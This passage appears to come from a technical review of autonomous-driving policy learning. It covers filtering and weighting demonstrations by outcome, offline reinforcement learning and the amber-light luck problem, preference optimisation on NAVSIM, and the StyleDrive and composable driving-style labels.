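The exact numbers deserve little weight because the simulator is very simple, three seeds leave a lot to chance, and Bedi chose an error he knew would be hard to see in the actions alone. The smoothness score did no better than guessing at finding the subtle defects, yet the policy trained on the clips it selected succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 55% without selection.

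The structural error has close counterparts in driving. A rolling stop is smoother than a full stop, and driving through a light that has just turned red is smoother than braking for it, so a smoothness filter would rate the illegal version higher in both cases. A score for agreement with typical driving would also favor rolling stops wherever most drivers make them. DemInf would not penalize a driver who rolls through every stop sign either, because that behavior is predictable.

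These errors are easy to find with more context, such as the position of the stop line and the state of the traffic light. A program can use these to check whether the car should have stopped and whether it stopped at the line. Smoothness is better used to compare clips that have already passed such checks.

### Evidence from driving

The robot studies have a clear measure of success, which is whether the nut ends up on the peg. But nearly every recorded drive reaches its destination, however well the person drove, so success alone can't separate good clips from bad ones.

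An early driving study, *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2021), used examples of good driving instead. The researchers had 1,200 recorded steps from a racing simulator that they knew were good, and 48,000 ungraded steps, half of which were good. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the 1,200 good steps, then graded each ungraded step by how well the network could reconstruct it. They then rewarded their policy for staying close to highly graded steps.

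The graded policy reached 87% of a perfect score, compared with 77% for a similar method that used only the known good steps. But a method that treated every ungraded step as bad reached 89%. Grading helped most with 600 known good steps, where the graded policy scored 80% and the method that used only those steps scored 59%. With only 100, the graded policy fell to 6%, because the network was trained on so little good driving that it classified unfamiliar driving as bad. The bad drivers were half-trained networks, whose faults are probably much easier to spot than a person's tailgating.

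Recent studies mostly select driving data for its usefulness rather than for how well the human drove. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) looks for the clips and frames that improve planning most for a given labelling budget. *AXE* (2026) adds 1,400 clips to a set of about 2,000, choosing rare manoeuvres, scenes unlike the existing data and scenes similar to those where the policy failed. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues estimate how much a score for following driving rules would improve with more data from each group of clips, then add data where the expected gain is largest. This method beat other selection methods with up to 80% less data.

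Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, come closest to grading single clips by their effect on a driving policy. They train a policy on real driving, test it on a separate set of scenes, and give each candidate clip i the value

value of clip i = Σ A_j g_ij

where the sum runs over the test scenes j. A_j is how far the policy's score in a scene is above or below its average. The other factor, g_ij, is an estimate of how much closer the policy would get to the recorded path in that scene if clip i counted slightly more in training. A clip therefore loses value if it would bring the policy closer to the recorded path in a scene that the policy handles badly. This is odd, and nearly the opposite of searching for clips that resemble failures, as *AXE* does.

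The method nevertheless worked. On a 100-point scale that combines safety, rule-following, progress and comfort, one policy scored 84.8 when trained on real data alone and 85.5 with all 208,413 candidates added. Adding a random quarter of them gave 85.7, and adding the most valuable quarter gave 88.3. In a separate test, removing either of the two least valuable fifths of the candidates raised the score, while removing the most valuable fifth lowered it by 1.3 points. But the candidates came from planning programs in a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish good human driving from bad.

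Xu and colleagues also valued the same clips for three different policies, and the rankings barely agreed. For any two policies, the most valuable quarters shared about 15% of their combined clips, compared with 14% for two quarters chosen at random. Xu and colleagues conclude that a clip's value depends on the policy that learns from it. The estimates for single clips may instead be mostly noise, and useful only when averaged over thousands of clips. Training the same policy twice from different random starts and comparing the two rankings would help settle this. If Xu and colleagues are right, a developer must revalue the whole log for each new model, but can reuse a labeler's grade for how well someone drove.

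## Weighting demonstrations by their outcomes

A developer can compute a score for each clip from its outcome, such as how long the drive took and whether it ended in a crash, instead of having labelers watch and judge it. Clips with better scores then count more in training. This requires the developer to specify a reward function, which imitation was meant to avoid.

### Return, value and advantage

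A reward r is a number for each moment of driving, for example −1 for every second of travel and a large negative number for a crash. The return R is the sum of the rewards from one moment to the end of the recording:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count less. The value V(s) is the recorded drivers' average return from situation s onwards. The advantage, A = R − V(s), measures how much better a drive turned out than the average drive from that situation.

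Suppose a driver loses one point per second and future rewards are not discounted. One driver takes 30 seconds to drive a stretch of road at night, when the average is 28. Another takes 90 seconds at rush hour, when the average is 110. Their returns are −30 and −90, and their advantages are −2 and +20. A filter that keeps the highest returns would keep the night driver, who was slightly slower than usual, and drop the rush-hour driver, who was much faster than usual. Filtering on return therefore partly selects for easy roads, much as counting hard braking per mile does. Filtering on advantage largely avoids this.

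### From keeping the best clips to weighting them

A filter treats a clip just above the cut-off the same as the best clip in the log. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), Peng, Kumar and colleagues instead give each recorded action the weight

w = exp(A/β)

in the behaviour cloning formula. With β = 10, the night driver's weight is 0.82 and the rush-hour driver's is 7.4. With β = 100 the weights are 0.98 and 1.22, which is close to plain imitation. With β = 1 the rush-hour clip would have a weight of 485 million, and Peng and colleagues cap the weights because such values make training unstable.

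The exponential comes from a constrained optimisation problem. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest average advantage among those that stay within a fixed distance of the recorded driving. They measure that distance by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The solution is

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp(A/β) / Z(s)

where μ is the recorded drivers' policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The less the policy may depart from the recordings, the larger β is. An action that nobody took has μ = 0, so its probability stays at zero whatever its advantage might have been.

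### Joining good parts of different drives

Suppose Ana approaches a roundabout in the faster lane but hesitates at the entry for 10 seconds. Ben loses 10 seconds in the slower lane but enters promptly. Both lose the same amount of time, so weighting by the return of each whole drive gives Ana's lane choice no more weight than Ben's.

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy for a reward from recorded data alone, can combine the two drives. It usually trains a critic, a network that estimates the expected return Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. The critic learns from one step at a time:

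Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next situation. Ben's clip shows that a car at the entry can get in without delay, so the critic can rate Ana's lane without blaming it for her later hesitation. The resulting policy takes Ana's lane and then enters like Ben, although nobody recorded that drive.

How well this works depends on V(s′). *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits V with an asymmetric squared error. Errors where Q is above V have weight α, and the others have weight 1 − α (in the notation of *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025). If half the drivers at the entry lose 10 seconds and half lose none, the average is −5, but the fitted value with α = 0.9 is −1. As α approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then learns from the recorded actions, each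 weighted by exp((Q − V)/β), as in advantage-weighted regression.

The ordinary average would be enough to prefer Ana's lane. Aiming near the best action matters when a move helps only if the driver follows it with one that few people make, as when a driver changes lanes early to use a short gap later.

### Where critics fail outside the data

Standard Q-learning sets V(s′) to the highest Q of any action, including actions that nobody took. The critic's estimates for those actions are guesses, and taking the maximum selects the guesses that are too high. Suppose every driver in a log leaves at least half a metre when passing parked cars, and the faster drivers leave less room than the slower ones. A critic might extrapolate that leaving 5 centimetres is better still, and the log contains no scrapes that would correct this estimate. Training the policy by having it drive in a simulator would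 soon expose the mistake.

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem by never asking the critic about unrecorded actions. Conservative Q-learning allows such queries but adds a multiple of this penalty to the critic's loss:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over possible actions, so the first term is close to the highest Q among them. Training therefore lowers high estimates unless the recorded action's estimate is also high. Both methods keep the policy close to what people did, so neither can find a good response that is missing from the log.

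These methods can also be sensitive to their settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that single changes to implicit Q-learning, such as a different learning rate, a higher α or no reward normalisation, lowered its total score by 14% to 17%. Developers usually find good settings by trying the policy out, which they can't do with only a log.

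### Asking for a good return

Return conditioning trains the policy with each clip's return as the label and needs no critic. When the car drives, the developer asks for a high return. *RvS* (2021), which brings several such methods into one framework, uses the average reward over the remaining time steps as the label. Training is ordinary supervised learning, so it doesn't rely on extrapolated values that could be wrong. One policy can also aim for different levels of performance.

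Because the method is this simple, it cannot join parts of different drives. Ana's and Ben's clips are both labeled −10 at the start, and no clip shows what a driver who loses no time would do.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for what the policy learns:

π(a | s, R) = μ(a | s) · f(R | s, a) / f(R | s)

Here f is the probability density of ending with return R. The policy favours actions that often came before the requested return, even if their average result was poor.

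### Luck at an amber light

Suppose running a certain amber light saves 20 seconds and causes a crash one time in 10,000. A log records 10,000 drivers who ran the light, one of whom crashed, and 10,000 who stopped.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 clips of drivers running a red light, one of which ends in a crash, along with clips of drivers who stop. If a developer keeps only the fast, crash-free clips, the filter removes every clip of stopping and keeps 9,999 clips of drivers who made the same choice as the one who crashed but were luckier. A policy trained on these clips learns to run the light every time, and a larger log filtered the same way would not change that.

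Expected value gives all 10,000 outcomes equal weight. If a crash counts as a loss of C seconds, running the light saves an average of 20 − C/10,000 seconds compared with stopping. Running is therefore better unless C is above 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. Somebody has to choose C, because the log doesn't show how many seconds a crash should count for.

In this case, almost any sensible price for a crash is high enough. At $20 an hour, 56 hours comes to about $1,100, and most crashes cost more. But if the manoeuvre caused a crash once in 10 million times, the threshold would be about $1.1 million, and reasonable people would disagree about whether a typical crash is worse than that.

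The table shows how often each method's policy would run the light, with β = 20 seconds for the weighted ones.

| Method | Crash costs 100,000 seconds | Crash costs 1,000,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop only the crash clip | 50% | 50% |
| Keep fast, crash-free clips | 100% | 100% |
| Ask for a return of 20 seconds saved | 100% | 100% |
| Weight by each clip's own return | 73% | 73% |
| Weight by expected return | 62% | 2% |
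| Take the action with the highest expected return | 100% | 0% |

Weighting each clip by its own return fails however large the crash penalty is. A larger penalty lowers the weight of the one clip that ends in a crash, which is already almost zero, and the other 9,999 clips keep their high weights. The derivation by Peng and colleagues uses expected returns, but their basic algorithm uses the return of each recorded drive. In practice, they replace part of that return with value estimates, which remove some of the luck by averaging over many drives.

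A critic's training data also needs to include crashes. A log with 10,000 runs of this light has a 37% chance of containing none. If a developer deletes every crash clip before training, even as a safety measure, the critic can't learn that running the light can lead to a crash.

### Repairs for luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analyse this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their simplest example, an agent can take a certain payment of 1 or choose between two gambles. One gamble has a 50% chance of paying 1 but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded agents chose all three options equally often, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

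They prove that a policy of this kind can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome would not help predict how the world responds to the agent's actions. "Fast and crash-free" does not meet this condition at the amber light, because it implies that the cross traffic stayed clear.

Their repair, ESPER, has three steps:

1. Group the recorded drives so that the group helps to predict what the agent did but gives no help in predicting how the world responded. Two networks with opposing goals learn this grouping.
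2. Compute the average return of each group.
3. Train a policy with that average as the label, in place of each drive's own return.

The drivers who ran the amber light, including the one who crashed, would form one group and all get the same label. The developer would still have to decide how large a penalty to assign to the crash.

ESPER scored 0.99 out of a possible 1.0 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return conditioning and 0.61 for conservative Q-learning. At the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81, return conditioning 0.57 and conservative Q-learning 0.70. Conservative Q-learning also reached 1.0 in the gambling example, so a critic is enough in simple situations.

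In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested the problem on driving. In their first test, a simulated car follows another that unpredictably either brakes hard at the last moment or speeds away, with equal probability. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The training data came from controllers with different levels of aggression, some of which crashed.

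| Policy | Drives without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 58.0 |
| Ask for the highest return in the data | 50% | 28.5 |
| Ask for the best controller's average return | 100% | 68.9 |
| Ask for a hand-tuned return | 100% | 73.4 |
| Villaflor and colleagues' repair | 100% | 78.5 |
| Best controller in the data | 100% | 78.6 |

The policy conditioned on the highest target return crashed every time the car in front braked. The best target was hard to predict, which is a serious drawback if finding it involves crashing.

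Their fix learns one model of the driver and another of the world. It generates several ways to drive and up to 16 ways traffic could respond, then picks the way to drive with the best worst-case outcome. Such a planner would stop at the amber light without needing an exact penalty for a crash, as long as a crash counts as worse than a 20-second wait and appears in one of the generated futures. An event that happens once in 10,000 times probably wouldn't appear among only 16 futures. If the planner did consider such rare events, it might also stay stopped at a green light, because someone could run the red.

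The effect was smaller in a more realistic simulator. In dense traffic in an unfamiliar town, a policy asked for the highest return succeeded on 92% of drives and behaviour cloning on 95%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Implicit Q-learning did best, at 99%. On a harder set of routes, the policy asked for the highest return scored 63 points and behaviour cloning scored 52. These results don't show how much luck matters on real roads, because a few hundred test drives would almost never include a one-in-10,000 crash.

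A developer can also limit how often a harm may happen instead of assigning it a penalty, but choosing the limit is as much a value judgement as choosing the penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests such a limit in a grid world with lava. With a limit of 1%, the trained policy entered the lava about as often as the limit allowed because that helped it reach the goal. Similarly, a limit of one crash per 20,000 approaches to the amber light would let a car run the light half the time.

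### Reinforcement learning on driving logs

Waymo ran an early large test on real driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their method isn't purely offline, because the policy also practises in a simulator that replays the recorded traffic. It maximises

return + λ · log-likelihood of the recorded actions

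The reward covers only safety. The car loses up to 1 point per time step as it comes within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 as it approaches and crosses the road edge. The policy learns everything else, including obeying traffic lights, by imitation.

A separate model ranked the segments by how likely Waymo's planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. All the policies in the table trained on the hardest 10%. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

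| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning with imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Over all segments, it failed no less often and covered noticeably less distance. A reward without a term for progress does not penalize slow driving, and adding a small progress term restored much of the lost distance without much loss of safety.

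The simulator may make the combined method look worse than it would be among drivers who brake, because replayed cars can't react when the policy departs from the recording. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 happened because a replayed car hit the policy's car after such a departure, compared with only 6 of 40 for the better imitation method.

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, reports a much larger gain from offline training on Waymo's public data. He trained two policies with the same network design on about 200,000 nine-second scenes, one by behaviour cloning and one by conservative Q-learning. The Q-learning reward has a weight of 2 for following the route, −5 for being less than 2.5 seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead and −3 for uncomfortable movement. In 1,000 new scenes, the cloned policy had a success rate of 17.3% and a collision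 rate of 31.1%, while the Q-learning policy had rates of 54.4% and 4.1%.

The direction of this result is plausible, but a weak baseline probably explains much of its size. The behaviour cloning policy crashes in almost a third of nine-second scenes, which is far worse than Lu and colleagues' version, although the data and simulators differ.

An ordinary technical choice in Guillen-Perez's reward also limits how heavily a crash can be penalized. To keep training stable, he keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1, and he uses a discount factor of 0.95. The total return therefore stays between −20 and 20, so even the worst crash can lower it by at most 40 points. A one-in-10,000 chance of that loss lowers the expected return by 0.004 points, which is less than almost any gain in progress would add. The reward also has no term for traffic lights, so only the method's preference for recorded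 actions would discourage the car from running the amber light.

The recorded driving matters as much as the reward. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) trained a policy on drives by an existing policy with added noise. The resulting policy balanced safety and progress better than several imitation methods did. When the data came from a random policy instead, the trained policy completed 72% of its routes but didn't learn to drive safely.

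### Learning from pairs of paths

Preference optimisation replaces the return with comparisons. For each scene, the developer needs a preferred path w and a rejected path l. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

where π₀ is the policy after imitation and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred path becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In this formula, a larger β usually keeps the policy closer to π₀.

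The rejected path can be one the policy proposed but no human drove. Training can therefore make the policy's own mistakes less likely, which weighting recorded clips can't do directly.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes several sources of preference pairs, including rule-based scores, vision-language models and moments when a human takes over. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains the policy to imitate what the expert did after taking over, then treats the expert's action as preferred to the policy's current prediction. The CMU Robotics Institute describes doctoral work that asks people which high-level intention they prefer, such as yielding or going, and uses the answers to relabel poor demonstrations. Relabelling corrects the response but keeps the situation in the data, so it avoids one of the main drawbacks of filtering.

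Preference training seems to work best when combined with imitation. *VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model to choose between paths and tested the resulting policy with the 0-to-10 human rater score that Waymo introduced with WOD-E2E. Preference training without human data scored 7.44, and combining it with imitation of the raters' favourite path scored 8.16. Replacing the model's preferences with the raters' own lowered the combined score to 8.01, possibly because the human data gave only three pairs per scene, while the model supplied up to 11 comparisons.

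### When the same score trains and tests the policy

Many of these studies measure success on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings. The policy sees one moment and plans the next four seconds, and the benchmark checks the plan against traffic that, in its first version, doesn't react. The score for each scene is

no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

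with each part between 0 and 1. Published results multiply the average by 100. Human drivers score 94.8 and lose almost all their missing points on progress.

In this formula a crash loses at most the points for one scene. A manoeuvre that causes a crash once in 10,000 scenes therefore improves the average if it raises progress by more than about 0.02 percentage points. The second version adds checks for traffic lights and lane keeping, but it ignores any violation that the recorded human also committed, including habits that drivers share.

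Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the first version's score for both training and testing in *DriveDPO*. They first train the policy to prefer, among 8,192 possible paths, those that are close to the human's path and have a high score. In the preference stage, the rejected path is close to the human's but scores below 0.3 out of 1. This teaches the policy to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous.

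| Training | Collision part | Progress part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human path only | 97.6 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Benchmark score only | 95.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Training on the score alone raised the total over imitation but almost doubled the points lost to collisions, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving. Adding the human path helped even by the benchmark's own measure. (*Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* gains about 0.2 points more by building pairs that differ in one aspect of driving at a time.)

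The gain looks smaller on Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes with traffic that reacts. There DriveDPO completed 30.6% of routes without a violation, compared with 30.0% for TCP, an older method, a difference of one or two routes. Shang and colleagues don't give a Bench2Drive result without the preference stage, so that stage's contribution there is unknown.

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive rank driving methods similarly. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive's driving score. Distance from the human path, the older measure, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving. The main exception to the agreement was SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores on NAVSIM and ranked third there overall, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang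 and colleagues attribute the lower rank to SafeDrive's caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving.

The correlation is only 0.6 among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores, where it matters most. Yang and colleagues list three more methods with results on both benchmarks, all of which refine an imitation policy with rewards or preferences. Adding them lowers the correlation over all methods from 0.90 to 0.63. One of them, EvaDrive, scores 94.9 on NAVSIM, slightly above the human drivers, but completes only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes without a violation. The 0.63 is a rough figure because Wang and colleagues checked that each of the original methods used matching configurations on both benchmarks, and the three added methods haven't been checked this way. Still, the drop is what we would expect if training on a score raises the score faster than it improves the driving.

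Random variation in training is a less likely explanation for the high scores. *CLOVER* (2026) reaches 94.5 on NAVSIM, and three training runs from different random starts differed by less than 0.02 points. A gain of half a point can therefore be repeatable without making the car drive better. A method can also help more than its NAVSIM gain indicates. *DriveMind* (2026) scores only 81.0 on NAVSIM, where its method for tracking uncertainty about other road users adds 2.8 points, but the same method helps much more on Bench2Drive.

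Comparing benchmarks this way is also weak because researchers usually train a separate network for each one. A stricter test trains a network on one score and runs it unchanged under another. *Driving on Registers* (2026) does this by taking a planner trained with NAVSIM's own score weights and running it, without retraining, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. *FPD-Drive* (2026) uses HUGSIM in the same way, at four levels of difficulty. To isolate the effect of the training score, researchers would also need to run the same network in HUGSIM before and after the reward or preference stage.

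Even this test would miss rare faults. NAVSIM's main test set has about 12,000 scenes. If all of them were approaches to the amber light, a policy that always ran the light would crash about once.

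## Conditioning a policy on driving style

Filtering, grading and weighting all require ranking driving from worse to better, but some differences between drivers can't be ranked this way. On a dry motorway, one driver may stay 2 seconds behind the car ahead and another 3, and a driving examiner would pass both. Dropping either driver loses good data, but a policy trained on both without labels to distinguish them may mix their styles. Conditioning allows the developer to keep both, in this case by using a label that specifies a driving style instead of a return.

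### The driver who is always 15% over

A difference between two drivers is a matter of style if a careful, competent person could drive either way. Choosing a following gap of 2 seconds or 3 is a matter of style, but keeping a gap of half a second is not, even if a driver does it consistently.

Speeding is harder to classify. Suppose Marta always drives 15% over the limit but is smooth, looks far ahead and never tailgates. Statistically, her speeding looks like a style, since it is consistent and distinguishes her from other drivers. Tesla's software used to treat speeding as a style. Version 13 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) let owners set an offset such as 10% or 15% over the posted limit, according to an owner's complaint reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916*.

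By the test above, Marta's speeding is a fault, at least if "careful and competent" includes obeying traffic rules, as it does in the UK's draft principles. In a 30 km/h zone, her extra speed can cause a collision. Suppose a child steps out 12.7 metres ahead, and the driver takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 30 km/h, the car stops just in time. From Marta's 34.5 km/h, it hits the child at 23 km/h. The case against her is weaker on a motorway where everyone else is also 15% over the limit, because a car that keeps to the limit makes others brake and overtake.

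Marta's clips are still worth having. A developer could label every clip with the ratio of the car's speed to the limit, train on all of them, and ask for a ratio of at most 1 when the car drives. The policy could then learn from Marta how to read a junction and from other people how fast to approach it. This requires a correct speed limit for every clip and enough drivers who keep to the limit in similar scenes. The resulting policy can also drive at 1.15 times the limit on request, so somebody has to decide whether to block requests above 1.

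### How StyleDrive labels a clip

Most style labels are cruder than a speed ratio. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 clips as aggressive, normal or conservative. The clips come from OpenScene, a public dataset that includes more than 16 drivers in the United States and Singapore. The procedure has five steps:

1. A program uses a detailed map to sort each clip into one of 11 road situations, such as following a lane, changing lanes or entering a roundabout.
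2. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about video, adds what the map can't show, such as whether there is a car ahead or a pedestrian near the crossing.
3. Rules for that situation turn the car's speed, acceleration and gaps into a label. The thresholds come from how the recorded drivers behaved in the same situation, with adjustments by experts.
4. The vision-language model produces a second label from the video and the motion data, in answer to questions such as whether the car is merging assertively or yielding.
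5. The clip becomes aggressive if either label is aggressive, conservative only if both are conservative, and normal otherwise. People review the borderline cases.

The rules vary with the situation. If a car is behind in the target lane, a lane change counts as aggressive when any of peak acceleration, variation in acceleration or change of heading is high. If the target lane is empty, the average speed must also be high. At a crosswalk, a clip counts as conservative if the car's average speed is below 2 m/s, whatever else the car does.

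Step 5 deliberately labels a clip aggressive if either the rules or the model does, but conservative only if both do. When Hao and colleagues inspected the labels, they found that the model often confused normal with conservative driving at low speed, while the rules and the model each caught aggressive clips that the other missed. But this asymmetry can inflate the number of aggressive labels. If each source wrongly marked 5% of normal clips as aggressive, and their errors were independent, almost 10% of normal clips would be labeled aggressive. The same error rate for conservative would mislabel only 0.25%. In lane following, 10.8% of clips are labeled aggressive and 4.1% conservative, and some of that imbalance may come from step 5.

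The labels also mix style with quality. Under one rule, a clip counts as aggressive if the driver spends too much time at an unsafe following distance. In an example from Hao and colleagues, the aggressive driver ignores a merging car and keeps going fast. A policy that learns "aggressive" from such clips learns bad driving along with brisk driving. The "normal" label can also include bad driving, because it covers whatever most of the recorded drivers did. The intersection rules use speed, acceleration and gaps but don't check whether the car stopped at a stop sign, so a rolling stop can easily count as normal.

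Splitting the data into three styles also leaves some styles with no examples in some locations. Inside roundabouts, 91.4% of clips are normal, 8.6% are aggressive and none are conservative. In car parks, every clip is normal. If a passenger asks for conservative driving in either place, the network must generalize from conservative clips recorded elsewhere.

### What the planners gained

Hao and colleagues gave the labels to four existing planners as three extra inputs, one of them set to 1 and the others to 0. They tested the planners on a modified version of the NAVSIM score. The checks for collisions and for staying on the road are unchanged, but the others depend on the style label or on the recorded human. An aggressive clip allows 20% more acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) before the planner loses comfort points, and a conservative clip allows 20% less.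 A predicted collision counts against the planner if it is less than 0.8 seconds away in an aggressive clip, 1.0 in a normal one and 1.2 in a conservative one. The progress part is

1 − 1.2 × ((planner's distance − human's distance) / tolerance)²

with a minimum of 0. The tolerance is 3 to 7 metres, depending on how far the human went. If the human covered 27 metres in four seconds, the tolerance is 6 metres, and a planner that covers either 24 or 30 gets 0.7. The original score never penalises a planner for going too far.

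| Planner | Score without labels | Score with labels |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP, which has no cameras | 63.7 | 60.0 |
| TransFuser | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| WoTE | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | 79.3 | 84.1 |

The three planners that can see the road improved. Hao and colleagues conclude that style labels bring a planner closer to human behaviour, but one of their own tests suggests that style explains little of the gain. They gave DiffusionDrive the same label in every scene, whatever the human had done:

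| Label given to DiffusionDrive | Total score | No-collision part | Progress part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip's own label | 84.1 | 97.8 | 84.8 |
| Always aggressive | 83.0 | 97.4 | 84.0 |
| Always normal | 83.5 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Always conservative | 83.9 | 98.2 | 81.4 |

When every test scene was labeled "aggressive", which is wrong for most of them, the planner kept 3.7 of the 4.8 points it had gained. When every scene was labeled "conservative", it lost only 0.2 points. So most of the benefit doesn't depend on having the right label at test time. The labels may have made training easier by accounting for differences in how people drove in similar scenes, or the extra layers that process the label may have helped by themselves. Training another copy with shuffled labels would distinguish between these explanations.

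The planners' paths also moved closer to the human's. DiffusionDrive's average error fell by 14%, from 1.17 to 1.00 metres. The lower error is weaker evidence than it looks because the label comes from how the human drove through the clip, so an "aggressive" label hints that the car is about to go fast.

### Labels that describe the scene

In October 2026 a second group checked what the StyleDrive labels measure. In *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the labels account for 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration and 1.2% of the variation in peak braking among the human paths in NAVSIM's test set. Grouping the same paths by speed accounted for 38% to 40%.

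The conservative label did worst. The median speed in conservative clips was 0.45 m/s, and in 77.5% of them the car was moving at less than 2 m/s. Of all the clips in which the car stood still, 87% had this label. A car waiting at a red light or in a queue shows nothing about driving style, because any driver would wait there. The crosswalk rule, for example, labels a clip conservative based on low speed alone.

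Hao and colleagues set their label thresholds separately for each situation, so pooling all the clips could hide real differences. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this by adjusting for the type of scene, turning, the road and whether there was a car ahead. After the adjustment, the labels added 3.7% to the explained variation in how harshly people drove, and nothing for how close they came to others.

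Leaving out near-stationary clips would remove the most obvious errors, but a carmaker can do better by labelling drivers instead of clips. It has thousands of miles of driving from each owner, so it can compare Marta's driving with her neighbours' on the same roads and give all her clips one label. A telematics score can similarly compare hard braking with the local average. Marta's label would describe a lasting habit but would be wrong on days when she drives out of character.

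### Style as a dial

Zheng and colleagues propose replacing the three labels with a continuous setting. They treat six published planners as if they were six drivers, each with its own habits, and transfer those habits to a single network. For each planner they train a small add-on, leaving the rest of the network fixed, so that the network produces that planner's paths. Inside the network, a scene x becomes a list of numbers h₀(x) without the add-on and h₁(x) with it. The difference is the style direction for that scene, and a strength α controls how far to follow it:

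h₀(x) + α (h₁(x) − h₀(x))

At α = 0 the car drives in the network's own style, and at α = 1 it fully adopts the planner's. The method can also blend several add-ons, with weights that sum to 1. A flow-matching decoder turns the result into 16 candidate paths, and a separate program picks the one with the best predicted safety and progress. Changing α or the weights requires no retraining, so a car could have a slider for driving style.

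The table shows the slider for DiffusionDriveV2, the most assertive of the six. Harshness combines peak acceleration, peak braking and jerk, and human driving is 0 on this scale.

| Strength α | NAVSIM score | Harshness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 92.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 94.1 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 94.7 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 94.1 | 3.24 |

Increasing the strength always makes the driving harsher, but unevenly. Harshness barely changes over the first quarter of the slider, and most of the increase comes in the next two quarters. Harshness also changes unevenly in blends. Mixing 60% DiffusionDriveV2 with 40% GTRS, the smoothest of the six, gave a harshness of 2.7, while a weighted average would be about 2.0. That blend had the best score of all, 95.4, slightly above the human drivers' 94.8.

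Zheng and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that strong style doesn't reduce safety, but the scores support only a narrower claim. The six planners differ in skill as well as style, and the add-ons seem to transfer both. At full strength, the assertive style lost 0.5 points on the no-collision part of the score, the network without any style lost 1.2, and the smooth GTRS style lost 2.5. A passenger who moved the slider towards smoothness would have more collisions in the test. GTRS itself lost only 0.7, so the extra collisions come from something lost in the transfer, not from smooth driving itself.

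NAVSIM's comfort check is not useful here because the assertive style's comfort score stayed at 100 even though its peak acceleration rose fivefold between α = 0 and α = 1.

Following distance is a bigger weakness of the method. All six planners kept more room around the car than the human drivers did, but all six transferred styles, including the smooth ones, kept less. Zheng and colleagues say it is still an open question whether closeness can be controlled separately, and suspect that NAVSIM has too few tight interactions to tell. For now, the slider can produce a car that accelerates and brakes gently but follows the car in front too closely, and following distance is one of the first things passengers notice.

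How much of this applies to people is also uncertain. After adjustment for the scene, the choice of planner explained 23% of the variation in harshness, while the StyleDrive labels explained 3.7%. But each planner drove every scene, which makes its habits easy to isolate, and the analysis treated all the human drivers as one. Fleet data would be needed to show that individual people are as consistent as planners.

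### Whether people want a car that drives like them

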